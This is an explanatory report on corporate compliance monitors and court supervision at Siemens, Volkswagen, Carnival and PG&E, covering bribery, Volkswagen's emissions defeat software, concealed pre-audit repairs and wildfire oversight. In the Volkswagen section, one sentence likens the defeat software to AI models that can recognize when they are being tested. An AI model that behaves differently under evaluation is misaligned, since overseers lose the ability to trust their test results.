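The price gaps that had worried Liu persisted. In August 2019 a university in Sichuan paid a reseller $5.1 million for a Siemens MRI scanner. Four months earlier, a Beijing institute had bought the same model directly from Siemens for $2.1 million. The reseller attributed the difference to installation, transport, warranty service, spare parts and taxes, and Siemens told Knight that resellers set their own prices and often supply more than is listed in the tender. These extras could explain part of the $3 million gap, and the gap alone does not prove a bribe.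 But Siemens instructs staff in its conduct guidelines to question unusually high prices.

Siemens also kept working with Beijing Sanoqiang, a distributor implicated in rigged bidding for medical equipment in 2013. The company told Knight that the distributor had cooperated with investigators, that the salesperson responsible had left in 2014 and that the deals had not involved Siemens products. It also said it stops working with distributors when it finds misconduct, and cited Waigel's favorable assessment.

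### The evidence that Siemens improved

The strongest outside endorsement came from Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises on which companies the country's sovereign wealth fund should avoid. In 2007 the council recommended excluding Siemens because of the risk of gross corruption, but the finance ministry put the company under observation instead. In June 2012 the council advised ending the observation because it thought Siemens was unlikely to pose a higher risk of corruption than comparable companies.

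One of its examples was a power plant contract in Kuwait. In early 2011 three Siemens employees agreed to pay €1.25 million in bribes to win the €180 million contract. After an outsider tipped off the company, it stopped the payment, dismissed three managers and informed the SEC and prosecutors in Munich. It also lost the contract. Before 2007, by contrast, managers who had admitted bribery left with ordinary retirement packages. Because the tip came from outside, the case is better evidence of how Siemens responded to bribery than of its ability to detect it.

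The council did not test the controls itself. It met Siemens every year and also met Waigel, and many of its figures came from Siemens. It also judged Siemens's risk against that of its competitors. Siemens could be no riskier than they were and still have a serious problem in China, where employees of two competitors had testified to the same kind of bribery.

Siemens's internal figures are harder to interpret. Reports through its whistleblower channels rose from 539 in 2008 to 715 in 2012, while disciplinary sanctions fell from 909 to 266, according to 100Reporters' *Siemens Confidential*. The company may have been punishing less, or it may have finished with the old scandal and moved on to milder offenses, but it would not say which. The historian Hartmut Berghoff, who has written extensively about Siemens, told 100Reporters that violations still occurred but that the company was far more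 likely to uncover and punish them than in 2007.

At least part of the new system was still in place thirteen years after Waigel's last report. Siemens' *Sustainability Statement* for fiscal 2025 lists a global reporting system and an external ombudsperson for whistleblowers.

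## Volkswagen: three years of outside audit after the emissions fraud

Volkswagen's monitor also held a second post that required public reports, so outsiders could follow part of the reform as it happened, whereas the public learned about the work of Siemens's monitor mainly through a lawsuit. The public reports covered whether Volkswagen had taken the steps it promised. Separate reports, which remained secret, gave the monitor's judgment of whether those steps would prevent another fraud.

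### Software that recognized the test

A carmaker can sell a new model in the United States only with a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, the company must show that representative test cars meet the emission limits, as EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* explains. The official test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds while staying in place.

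Volkswagen's software exploited that fixed pattern by recognizing the EPA's standard driving cycles, according to the court document on the engineer James Liang republished as Derechos' *Information*. During a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma. On the road, the software disabled some of the emission controls, as Volkswagen admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017). A 2014 update detected tests more accurately by also checking the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn on rollers, according to an indictment described in The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016).

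About 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software. The EPA expected approved repairs to cut nitrogen oxides from most of the cars with 2.0-liter engines by 80 to 90 percent. Repeating the official test would never have revealed the excess emissions, which researchers at West Virginia University found by measuring emissions on the road. The same difficulty arises in testing AI models that can recognize a test. Volkswagen first denied using the software and then admitted it in September 2015, but employees kept deleting files afterward, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported.

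On 10 March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It received a $2.8 billion criminal fine and three years' probation, and paid a $1.45 billion civil penalty. Its fines and settlements later totaled more than $33 billion, according to the Associated Press (2020).

Reuters' *U.S. monitor seeks more transparency from VW over emissions* (2018) notes that Volkswagen had insisted low-level executives were responsible. But in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company did not contest a fine calculation that added points because someone senior had taken part in the offense, condoned it or willfully ignored it. This supports Arlen and Kahan's suggestion that Volkswagen was the kind of company that needs a monitor, because its managers could not be trusted to police it. By the time of the plea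 agreement, Volkswagen had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three, but prosecutors considered its reforms incomplete.

### One person with two mandates

The plea agreement required a monitor. Two civil consent decrees, one with the federal government and one with California, required an "independent compliance auditor", and the federal decree gave both jobs to the same person. He was Larry Thompson, who as deputy attorney general had written the 2003 guidance on when to prosecute companies. Volkswagen proposed three candidates and the Justice Department chose Thompson, according to Failla's *Opinion and Order*, a 2021 ruling in a lawsuit over Thompson's first secret report. Some press accounts incorrectly say a judge appointed him.

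| | Monitor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Guilty plea | Civil consent decrees |
| Main question | Can the compliance program prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations? | Has Volkswagen done what the decrees require? |
| Reports | March 2018, February 2019, November 2019, and a certification report due by July 2020 | August 2018, September 2019 and June 2020 |
| Open to the public | No | Yes, except for business secrets and personal information |

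As auditor, Thompson worked from a checklist of the decrees' requirements. He sent each draft to the Justice Department and Volkswagen at the same time, and the company had 30 days to comment, but he decided what to change. As monitor, he had more freedom to judge the program as a whole. The first of his secret reports was 129 pages long, excluding notes and appendices, and contained 32 recommendations, which Volkswagen generally had to adopt within 150 days.

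Neither job covered Porsche, although Volkswagen owned it and Porsche's Cayenne was among the affected models. The monitorship excluded Porsche, according to a September 2020 announcement by Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm of Thompson's deputy for emissions. The federal decree gave Porsche its own list of reforms, including a separate certification unit and road tests, and made Volkswagen jointly liable for them. But Thompson audited only Volkswagen, Audi and two American subsidiaries, so his findings and certification don't apply to Porsche.

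### What the auditor checked

Parts of the federal decree governed how Volkswagen's engineers develop and approve software. The company had to follow its "Golden Rules", an internal handbook from January 2016 on developing engine-control software, testing cars for certification and referring problems to a product safety committee. It also had to train staff in these procedures and complete an internal audit of them within a year.

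Volkswagen had to move certification testing into a group separate from product development, so that the people who designed an engine no longer ran the tests it had to pass before the company could sell it. The new group could borrow technicians and facilities from other departments as long as it controlled the testing. An auditor can confirm this separation from organization charts and test records, but will find it much harder to learn whether a certification engineer would stand up to a development chief shortly before a launch.

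Road tests came closest to measuring results. The EPA certifies "test groups" of cars with similar engines and emission controls. For each model year from 2017 to 2019, Volkswagen had to measure the road emissions of a third of its groups with portable equipment, and the EPA could choose which ones. An independent firm had to test one car from each of two groups a year on American public roads, using its own methods. If Volkswagen certified 30 groups in a year, it would test ten cars and the outside firm two.

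Each test car had to be chosen at random from normal production, so Volkswagen could not submit a specially prepared one. The tests also had to include temperatures and air pressures outside the official procedure. Volkswagen had to publish the methods and results and could not withhold them as business secrets.

Such tests could have exposed the old software, which depended on recognizing the official driving pattern. Testing one car per group would be enough to detect a cheat installed in every car. But the decree set no pass-fail limit, because US law had no road-test standard for certifying cars. Volkswagen would have violated the decree by skipping a test, but not merely by getting a high reading.

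The decree's requirements on culture were less demanding. Volkswagen had to run a whistleblower system with trained staff, classify breaches of US environmental law as serious violations and report on how it handled alerts about them. It had to add a question about its integrity campaign to the annual staff survey. For teams whose work involved US environmental law, it had to add further questions to the managers' guides to the survey. Volkswagen had to address the answers and summarize those about the integrity campaign for the Justice Department, but it did not have to reach a set score.

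### The first public report and the withheld documents

Thompson's first public report came out on 27 August 2018, almost three years after Volkswagen's admission. The company had only just begun to take the steps needed to prevent another scandal and still lacked an adequate whistleblower program, according to The Irish Times' *Volkswagen's effort to avert more scandals insufficient, report says*. Hiltrud Werner, the board member for integrity and legal affairs, replied that much of the work was not visible from outside.

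The report listed two violations, both of which Volkswagen itself had disclosed. The company had failed to notify California regulators before certain vehicle tests, and it had left out some required material. Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal* describes the missing material as survey questions, while The Irish Times describes it as compliance information in a handbook for US managers. Both accounts probably refer to the questions that the decree required in the managers' guides. Both lapses were minor and easy to identify because the decree specified what Volkswagen had to do.

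Thompson also identified 176 "corrective actions" in 2017 and another 240 in 2018, according to Reuters, but the report gave no further details. As with Siemens's 114 recommendations, the totals do not show how important any of the actions were.

The most serious problem was Thompson's access to evidence. Volkswagen had blacked out parts of the documents it gave him, citing attorney-client privilege and the protection for material lawyers prepare for litigation. Reuters reported that the company also cited privacy. Thompson disputed some of these claims and had raised the redactions with company officials "on numerous occasions". He wrote that he could not do his job effectively unless the two sides resolved the issue before his next annual report. Volkswagen promised to improve the information it provided and to discuss the issue with him more often.

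Volkswagen had some reason to be cautious. German prosecutors had identified 39 suspects in the emissions case and were investigating whether executives had warned investors in time about its cost. Under the decree, the company could not claim privilege over Thompson's own work, so showing him a lawyer's memo might have made it easier for others to obtain the contents. But such memos might have shown who knew about the software and why nobody stopped it. Thompson needed to know this to judge whether the new controls dealt with the cause of the fraud.

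The decree's wording did not settle the dispute. Volkswagen had to resolve disagreements over privileged material "to the satisfaction of the Auditor", but only in a way "consistent with applicable law". If Thompson thought the company was violating its duty to cooperate, he had to notify the Justice Department. Failla also describes a project office at Volkswagen that collected and reviewed every document the monitor requested, to protect confidential and privileged information. The company therefore saw every requested document before Thompson did, and he could contest a redaction only if he knew about it. Volkswagen's announcement of the final audit does not mention how the dispute ended.

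### From the extension to certification

In November 2018, almost halfway through his three-year term, Thompson said that his team had read thousands of pages and spoken with hundreds of employees, and that it would now start testing whether the new procedures worked (Lincoln Daily News, *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal*).

In October 2019 the Justice Department and Thompson agreed to extend the monitorship by 90 days, to September 2020. Prosecutors could impose an extension of up to a year if they found that Volkswagen had failed to meet its obligations, but the company requested this one itself. Volkswagen said it had more than 100 processes to evaluate and needed to fix any weaknesses before Thompson could certify the program. The request suggests that the tests were more than a formality. It also shows that Volkswagen, with eight months of the original term left,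 did not expect to be ready on time.

The final public audit, in June 2020, found no new violations and concluded that Volkswagen had met its obligations under the decrees. The monitorship ended on 14 September, when Thompson announced that the company had also met its commitments under the plea agreement. In 2018 he had said he would have to certify that the program was "effective", but the plea agreement required only a program "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations. His certification meant that he thought Volkswagen had reached this weaker standard, and it did not establish that cheating had stopped.

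It also did not mean that the reforms were complete. Volkswagen counted nearly 300 new or revised internal rules and policies, but *Holistic integrity and compliance management system*, in its annual report for 2020, describes measures arising from Thompson's recommendations as still under way. Thompson called Volkswagen "a better organization" than it had been three years earlier and said it would need "continued vigilance".

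Outsiders cannot compare the certification with the monitor's recommendations. The *New York Times* and one of its reporters sued for his first secret report in February 2019, and the Justice Department argued that releasing it during the monitorship would make Volkswagen and its employees less candid. The department released a heavily redacted copy two months after the monitorship ended.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla then rejected the claim that all information about a compliance program is commercial, although a similar argument had helped keep parts of the Siemens reports secret. But she accepted another reason for secrecy, that Thompson had consulted so closely with prosecutors that the law could treat his advice like that of their own staff, which agencies may keep private, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of her ruling, *N.Y. Times Co. v. DOJ* (2021). In 2022 she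 ordered the department to release more background and factual material but let it withhold his recommendations and observations, according to the department's *The New York Times Co. v. DOJ* (2022).

### Volkswagen since 2020

Some outside oversight continued after Thompson left. In a 2019 settlement with the EPA to avoid exclusion from US public contracts, Volkswagen had agreed to a second auditor for three years, according to its *Independent monitor*. The company's behavior just after September 2020 therefore does not clearly show whether the reforms would last without supervision.

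In its annual report for 2023 (*Holistic integrity and compliance management system*), Volkswagen wrote that its integrity program had advanced faster than planned, citing consistently high scores on the integrity question in its staff survey. The decree had required a question of this kind, so at least one of the measures Thompson audited seems to have outlasted his term. But survey scores are weak evidence of honest conduct.

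A US Senate report also named Volkswagen among carmakers that had used parts from a supplier suspected of forced labor, according to Compliance Week's *All Volkswagen articles*. That problem is separate from the emissions fraud, and Thompson's certification covered only fraud and environmental law. Road tests of newer models by researchers whom Volkswagen neither hired nor warned would be better evidence of whether the emissions reforms lasted.

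## Princess Cruise Lines and Carnival: ships prepared in secret before inspections

Inspectors learn less about a company that knows when they are coming. While Princess Cruise Lines was on probation for dumping oily waste, its parent, Carnival Corporation, ran two secret programs to find and fix problems on ships before the court's auditors could record them. Outsiders can follow the case closely because the judge, Patricia Seitz of the federal court in Miami, made the monitor's reports public. The *Government's Final Status Report* (2022) gives the most detailed account of Carnival's resistance. Federal prosecutors wrote it partly in reply to a flattering report by Carnival, and they chose to focus on the worst conduct. The monitor's reports are more favorable to the company.

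### Oil dumping under an earlier compliance plan

Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Before pumping it into the sea, the crew must run it through an oil separator, and a meter checks how much oil is left. In 2013 an engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* saw crew members handling this water in a way meant to defeat the monitoring equipment. His supervisors condoned it, so he took photographs, resigned and went to the British maritime authorities, according to a letter to the US Sentencing Commission (Seitz, 2022). Investigators found similar violations going back to at least 2005 and similar practices on four other Princess ships.

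Princess pleaded guilty to seven felonies in December 2016. The following April, Seitz sentenced it to five years' probation and a $40 million penalty, made up of $30 million in fines and $10 million for conservation groups.

Carnival had been on probation before, after admitting in 2002 that it had falsified records to hide pollution from six ships. It had to follow a compliance plan that later covered Princess too. The Court Appointed Monitor (2018) noted in his first annual report that the *Caribbean Princess* was still subject to that plan when its illegal dumping began in 2005. The plan ended early, in August 2006. An employee who worked under both plans said that the company then "took their foot off the gas", and Carnival's chief maritime officer admitted that managers on shore had lost focus on the environment.

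### An auditor for the ships and a monitor for the company

The new plan was 57 pages long and applied to every Carnival ship authorized to operate in US waters, 75 of them at the end of the first year. A third-party auditor inspected ships and offices to see whether they followed the plan's detailed rules. For example, the pipe that carried water samples to the oil meter had to have numbered seals that would break if anyone disconnected it, and the auditor could check these seals on board.

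The monitor, a lawyer named Steven Solow, examined why violations kept happening. He looked at management, culture and internal investigations, and assessed the auditor's work. Every quarter he reported to Seitz, and the company and the prosecutors responded. She then held a hearing and set goals for the next one. Solow's title was "court appointed monitor", but Carnival had proposed him as its clear favorite on a list of three candidates. Seitz wrote that judges usually have to defer to such choices and that she was fortunate in this one.

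Over five years the auditor carried out 151 audits of ships and 31 of offices and other sites on shore. It recorded 1,011 findings, and all but twenty were resolved by the time of its closing report. Like the count of Siemens's completed recommendations, this total does not reflect severity, so a missing label counts as much as an illegal discharge.

The inspections did find problems that paperwork had not fixed. Plastic was getting into the food waste that ships discharged at sea. Carnival's engineers had reported this in a survey that the plan required, but the company ignored them and acted only after the auditor physically examined the food waste tanks.

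### Contracts, budgets and advance notice

Carnival began trying to limit Solow's work soon after his selection. According to the U.S. government, it drafted contracts that narrowly defined the tasks of both the monitor and the auditor. It asked to see audits in advance and used the budget to try to reduce the number of ship visits. Its general counsel at the time took an active part in these efforts. Solow submitted his first work plan on 1 August 2017, and Carnival objected to its scope and cost. The two sides did not agree on a replacement plan until 20 October, six months into the first year.

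A company that pays for its own supervision has a legitimate interest in what it costs. But the right to inspect any ship is of little use to a monitor whose budget covers visits to only a few. Prosecutors concluded that they and the judge should review supervision contracts, including the budgets, to protect the supervisors' independence.

Advance notice of audits gave Carnival time to prepare, but the company claimed that security rules made unannounced audits impossible. Ships must control who comes aboard, but a company could clear a group of auditors for the whole fleet without telling crews which ship they would visit.

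### The teams that went ahead of the auditors

From about June 2017, Carnival sent people to ships roughly a week before an audit to find and correct problems. The government's report calls them "SWAT" teams. As far as Solow could learn, they left no record of what they saw or fixed. Anchorage Daily News' *Judge threatens to ban Carnival cruise ships from US ports over environmental* quotes an email from AIDA, Carnival's German line, proposing a week on board before an audit to "avoid findings".

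Seitz learned of the program at a hearing on 4 December 2017 and told Carnival to stop, which the company promised to do. About five days later it began a second undisclosed program of ship visits, which ran until about 13 March 2018. An early 2018 email at its Holland America line listed preventing audit findings as a goal. The manager Carnival had put in charge of carrying out the compliance plan did not know about the second program.

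Carnival's violation was hiding the visits, and what the teams found, from the auditor and the monitor. The visits themselves were not the violation, since Carnival was supposed to find and fix faults, and many companies check their sites before an audit. Hiding them misleads an auditor, who judges the whole fleet by the ships inspected. Suppose 30 of the 75 ships in a hypothetical fleet have a faulty separator, and the auditor inspects 25 ships chosen at random. The auditor should find about ten faults and conclude that the fleet has a serious problem. If a team repairs those ships first, the auditor finds no faults and reports that the fleet is sound, while about 20 faulty ships are still at sea. Without a written record, the company's managers cannot learn from the repairs either.

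Inspections alone could hardly have exposed the secret preparations, because a ship prepared for an audit looks like a well-run ship. Solow's description of the first program cites interviews with employees, who also told him that audit grades could affect pay and bonuses. This gave people a reason to hide problems.

### Redefining a serious failure

Under the plan, the most serious audit finding was a "major non-conformity". Carnival proposed that a problem should not count as one if the company had discovered and fixed it. It also wanted to exclude broken pollution equipment when a similar backup was working. If a team on a ship visit had repaired a fault before an audit, the first change would have kept that fault out of the most serious category, even if the auditor later learned of it.

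The Justice Department, the Coast Guard, Solow and the auditor all rejected the proposal, and Carnival was told it could take the question to the judge. Instead, Joseph Servidio, a retired Coast Guard admiral who worked for Holland America, emailed former Coast Guard colleagues to seek their support. Carnival said he only wanted clarification. The company later admitted that contacting them violated its probation because it bypassed the required procedure.

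### Summoning the chairman

In March 2019 the court's probation office asked Seitz to revoke Carnival's probation. At a hearing on 10 April the company said it would contest the charges. Neither its chairman, Micky Arison, nor its chief executive, Arnold Donald, attended. "The people at the top are treating this as a gnat," Seitz said. She said both men would have to testify at the next hearing and that she was considering temporarily barring Carnival's ships from US ports. Carnival responded with a press statement saying others had apparently mischaracterized matters to the court. It withdrew the statement the next day, and Donald apologized in writing.

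On 3 June, with Arison and Donald in court, Carnival admitted six violations. Two concerned the ship visits, one concerned the attempt to redefine serious findings, and one concerned the compliance manager's lack of authority. The others were falsified training records on two ships and plastic dumped in Bahamian waters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty to Environmental Probation*. Carnival paid another $20 million and agreed to 15 extra audits a year, a new chief compliance officer and a director with compliance experience. If it missed restructuring deadlines, it would owe up to $1 million a day, rising to $10 million after ten days, as The Maritime Executive's *Carnival Corporation Agrees $20 Million Probation Deal* (2019) reported.

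The $20 million was about two days' profit for the company, which by Seitz's figures earned $3 billion to $4 billion a year before the pandemic. Seitz thought that the fines alone had little effect and that only her threat to close the ports to the company's ships got its leaders personally involved. She also called that threat a "nuclear option" and not very practical. A ban would have punished passengers and crews along with the company.

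Seitz ordered the top executives, Arison and Donald, to attend every later status hearing in person and explain what they had done. Employees, shareholders and reporters could listen by telephone. The government's report calls the order a turning point, and Seitz credits the order, the open hearings and the published reports with "modest gains". Nobody can separate the order's effect from those of the daily fines, the extra audits and the threat to port access, which all came within a few months. But Solow dated the leaders' shift from opposition to partial acceptance to the same period, which supports the view that pressure on individuals mattered.

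Solow, the monitor, reported in his closing letter that Carnival employees seemed more willing to come forward after the reports were published, because they could see that he was passing on their concerns and protecting their names (Court Appointed Monitor, 2022). Defenders of secrecy often argue the opposite, that employees will stop talking to a monitor if the public can read what they say, and the Justice Department had made a similar argument about Volkswagen. Solow had no comparison group, but his impression comes from five years of interviews.

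### The investigations office and the second revocation

Carnival was weakest at investigating its own failures. In his first report, Solow called the internal investigations "critically flawed" because they blamed individuals and missed wider causes. The plan required an independent office for this work. More than four years into probation, the office still could not decide the scope of its inquiries, and managers whose departments were under investigation reviewed and delayed its drafts. In at least one case, an executive named in hotline allegations received a draft report for comment.

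In October 2021 Solow and the auditor told Seitz that the underlying problem was a culture of avoiding bad news, including among top leaders. Seitz considered holding Carnival's officers in contempt but later dropped the idea. On 7 January 2022 the company pleaded guilty to a second breach of probation and paid $1 million. The investigators would now report to a committee of the board and could open inquiries themselves, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*.

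The hearings also showed the limits of summoning executives. Arison and Donald had signed a statement of facts that quoted the finding about culture, but when Seitz asked whether they agreed with the finding, they called it the monitor's and auditor's opinion. At the October hearing, Arison had said he did not recognize the company described in court, and cited a visit to a new ship, the *Mardi Gras*, where he found relations with the crew open and caring. An internal investigation later found that crew members on that ship had worked day and night bagging treated sewage by hand, in a room that reached 100 degrees Fahrenheit and once had to be evacuated because of toxic gas. Crews can prepare for a chairman's visit, as they can for an announced audit.

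### Carnival's account and the monitor's verdict

Carnival said throughout that the environment was a top priority. In the first year, senior managers told Solow that they were not denying any reasonable request for environmental spending. The company's final report to the court, in April 2022, listed its environmental initiatives and thanked the court, monitor and auditor for their guidance. Prosecutors objected that the report mentioned neither revocation, and they argued that almost all the changes came from the conviction and the court's supervision. Carnival deserved credit for some of them. Solow had credited it with measures beyond the plan's requirements, and it opened a $90 million training center in 2016, before the sentence.

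Carnival made substantial improvements. In the first year Solow knew of no repeat of the original crime, in which crews bypassed pollution equipment, dumped oily water and falsified the records. Carnival built up a corps of environmental officers and installed machines that break down food waste on most of its ships. It also created a central compliance department, which it had lacked until 2019. Employees used the hotline more, which Solow took as a sign of growing trust.

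Other violations continued. Seitz counted at least four cases of falsified records and more than 55 prohibited discharges in the first year. In the final year, investigators found that staff on several ships had mishandled food waste and that supervisors had abused those who objected. They also found that crews on more than one ship had falsified maintenance records. Officers still reported shortages of spare parts and staff.

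Solow's culture expert surveyed more than 75,000 employees in 2018 and 2019 and more than 55,000 in 2021. The score rose, but both times Carnival's culture ranked as "Apathetic", the second lowest of five levels. Trust, care and openness were below the average for the maritime industry, and many employees still feared retaliation. Seitz noted that the lines under supervision improved, while one that had left the probation because its ships no longer called at US ports seemed to get worse. This difference suggests that supervision contributed to the gains, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single line during a pandemic.

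Solow concluded that similar failures had probably become less likely but that significant risks remained. Many employees told him the company could have made the same progress in two or three years if it had not spent the first two resisting. They also feared that support for compliance would fade after probation, which ended on 18 April 2022.

### Pollution in Alaska after 2022

The best later evidence comes from Alaska, where Carnival is the largest cruise operator. Many of its ships there use open-loop scrubbers, which spray seawater through engine exhaust to remove sulfur and then release the dirty water into the sea. Seventeen ships, all Carnival's, reported more than 700 days on which they exceeded federal limits for this water in 2023 and 2024, according to KTOO's *These Alaska cruise ships are racking up hundreds of water quality violations* (2025).

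These violations show continued pollution, but not a return to the secret oil dumping of 2005 to 2013. The ships reported them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has rarely enforced the limits, and all but one of Carnival's Alaska ships had already broken the acidity limit by 2016.

Carnival's treatment of inspectors more closely resembles its conduct during probation. In September 2025 a state inspector on the *Discovery Princess* saw a sheen on the water and, the next morning, black globs near the scrubber outlet. She asked twice to see the scrubber data, but the staff refused and told her that everything was working properly. According to KTOO's *For months, Carnival Corp. has withheld water pollution data from Alaska regulators*, the ship's annual report later showed that it had exceeded the limits on both days. Staff on at least four other Carnival ships refused similar requests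 that year. Carnival argued that state law gave the inspectors no authority over scrubber water and that their sampling did not follow established protocols. The state's environment commissioner rejected the legal argument.

State inspectors also recorded ordinary violations. In 2025 the *Ruby Princess* received notices for discharging 42 cubic meters of chlorinated pool water without authorization and for exceeding a limit on organic pollution, according to the state's environment department (Alaska DEC, 2026). Ellfeldt (2026) reported in *Alaska quietly gutted its cruise ship inspection program this summer* that the state cut back its inspections that summer, so a future fall in recorded violations could simply mean that fewer inspectors were on board.

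## Pacific Gas and Electric: five years of court supervision and continued wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to 16 million people in northern California, started destructive fires in every year of its five-year probation. Unlike a bribe or a secret repair, these fires could not be hidden from the company's monitor. The judge concluded from the fires that supervision had failed. The monitor, whose team had also inspected pipelines, poles and tens of thousands of trees, reached a more mixed conclusion.

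### From gas pipelines to power lines

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and injuring 58. A federal jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, five for knowingly violating pipeline safety standards and one for obstructing the investigation. A corporation cannot go to prison, as Judge William Alsup later noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020), so his predecessor on the case imposed the maximum fine and the maximum term of probation. The probation began in January 2017, with a team from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis as monitor.

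The monitor's original task covered the compliance and ethics program, general safety, and 15 technical requirements for gas pipelines, but not wildfires. Nine months later, high winds blew trees and branches onto PG&E's power lines. The company's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires that October, and the fires killed 22 people. In November 2018 a worn hook on a transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 84.

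In January 2019 Alsup proposed conditions meant to ensure that PG&E caused no wildfires that year. The company would have to clear dangerous trees from its whole grid or turn off unsafe lines. PG&E's *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019) estimated that this would mean removing 100 million trees, at a cost of $75 billion to $150 billion. The company also argued that regulators, not a criminal court, should weigh fires against blackouts, and that the conditions had too little to do with the original crime. But it did not object to a larger role for the monitor.

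Alsup settled for less in April. He ordered PG&E to obey state law on clearing trees, meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan and pay no dividends until it complied with the tree rules. The monitor would now check the power lines too, partly through unannounced inspections.

### Alsup's explanation for the fires

Alsup wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) that the company had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, which burned 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. He noted that PG&E had pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over the Camp Fire, and wrote, "I must acknowledge failure." His death toll seems slightly too high. The monitor's final report, which Alsup published with the court's *Request for Critiques* (2021), lists 111 people who died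 in fires during the probation. The total reaches 113 only if two deaths from a 2015 fire are included.

Alsup put much of the blame on PG&E's use of contractors to find and cut the trees that threatened its lines. He thought the company outsourced this work to save on wages and to be able to argue in court, when a missed tree started a fire, that it had relied on professional arborists. The work was often poor. In July 2019 the monitor reported 3,280 risky trees that contractors appeared to have missed, according to Courthouse News. The monitor also found ten cases in which PG&E's records showed tree work that nobody had done. One of those trees had leaves burned by touching a live wire. In 2020 Alsup had PG&E hire about thirty inspectors of its own, and he later regretted not requiring more.

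PG&E had also neglected tree clearance for decades, and Alsup estimated that it was still at least seven years from catching up when probation ended. It was falling behind on equipment repairs too, with more than 516,000 repair orders open in mid-2021. That June, a rotten wooden crossarm broke and started a small fire. PG&E had known since August 2019 that the crossarm needed repair, and the work had been due in February 2020.

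Alsup's remaining explanation was that PG&E cared more about keeping the power on than about safety. His main evidence was how the company ran its program of deliberate blackouts.

### The power shutoff program

A tree that falls on a line with no power cannot cause sparks, so a utility can prevent fires by cutting power before a windstorm. PG&E had no program for this in October 2017 and introduced a limited one in 2018. The next year, after resisting Alsup's proposal to make shutoffs compulsory, it expanded the program fourfold, to about 30,700 miles of line.

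PG&E cut power eight times in 2019. Crews found 365 trees and branches on the dead lines, and the company estimated that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. Alsup wrote in 2022 that despite severe windstorms in 2019, no fire had started that year on a distribution line, the kind that runs on wooden poles within reach of trees. In 2020 he had made the narrower claim that fires from those lines had killed no one and destroyed no homes. Either result would be a great improvement on the two previous years. The shutoffs did not prevent the Kincade Fire in October 2019, which apparently began when a cable broke on a transmission tower. PG&E had inspected the tower three times that year, using climbers, a drone and workers with binoculars, without noticing the fault.

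Blackouts can disable medical devices and emergency communications, and many customers complained. According to Alsup, PG&E responded by loosening its criteria so that more lines stayed on. On 27 September 2020, during a windstorm, a gray pine fell on a live distribution line in Shasta County. The resulting Zogg Fire killed four people and destroyed 204 structures. Investigators at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, found four violations of its safety rules.

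PG&E describes the 2020 changes as better forecasting that let it cut power to smaller areas. It accepts that the area where the Zogg Fire began did not qualify for a shutoff under its 2020 models. In his closing comments, Alsup did not say whether PG&E would have turned off that line under the 2019 criteria, so the looser criteria are a plausible but unproven cause of the deaths.

PG&E acknowledged that in 2018 it had flagged a gray pine for removal at the spot where the tree stood, and three later patrols missed it, Courthouse News reported. The shutoff program could not make up for this mistake, because PG&E did not consider whether crews had cleared dangerous trees from a line when it decided where to cut power, according to Local News Matters. The company could not name an employee who had decided to leave the line on, because its risk model had never identified the line as a candidate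 for a shutoff and so nobody had made that decision, Courthouse News reported.

Alsup then proposed that PG&E consider every tree tall enough to hit a line when deciding whether to shut off power. The company offered to count the 30 percent most likely to hit one, which by one estimate would have increased customers' hours without power by 29 percent in 2019 and 21 percent in 2020. State officials objected that shutoffs should be a last resort. In spring 2021 Alsup made his proposal a recommendation instead of a requirement, partly in deference to the officials and partly because he feared that PG&E would use a court-approved formula as a defense in later lawsuits, according to Courthouse News.

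PG&E added data on trees to its 2021 model. The company calculated that the new model would have prevented the fires that destroyed 96 percent of the structures lost to fires from its equipment between 2012 and 2020. This is weak evidence that the model works, because the company had adjusted it with those fires in mind.

The Dixie Fire followed in July 2021 and burned more than 960,000 acres. Early one morning PG&E learned that a dam and a highway tunnel on a remote line had lost power. The line's only other customer was a railroad that had batteries. A tree had fallen on the line and blown two of its three fuses, but one wire stayed live and slowly heated the tree until it caught fire. A PG&E worker arrived more than nine hours after the first report. Alsup pointed out that the company could have turned off the line that morning without inconveniencing anyone.

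Two weeks later PG&E began adjusting its equipment to cut power faster when it detected a disturbance. It reported that ignitions on the adjusted lines fell by about 80 percent from the average of the previous three years. Across all high-risk areas, where it had adjusted less than half of the distribution lines, the drop was 46 percent. Alsup thought the new settings would have prevented the Dixie Fire and asked why PG&E had not introduced them earlier.

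### The prosecutors' reply and the monitor's final report

At a hearing in January 2022, Alsup complained that five years of probation had gone "down the drain". Noah Stern, a federal prosecutor, disagreed and cited the monitor's finding that gas safety had improved substantially. Alsup conceded that calling the probation a total waste was an overstatement, Courthouse News reported.

The monitor's final report, from November 2021, supports Stern on gas. PG&E had pressure-tested 540 miles of pipeline, more than the 500 required, and the monitor's team attended several of the tests and checked the mileage. But PG&E also reinspected about 47,600 reported gas leaks because staff might have closed the reports without proof that the leaks had stopped. It was then slow to set up the office meant to prevent a repeat, and had to recheck another 8,000.

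No pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since 2010, but this is weaker evidence of reform than it seems because such explosions are rare. A utility that had one every twenty years on average would still have a better than even chance of going eleven years without one. The pressure tests are stronger evidence.

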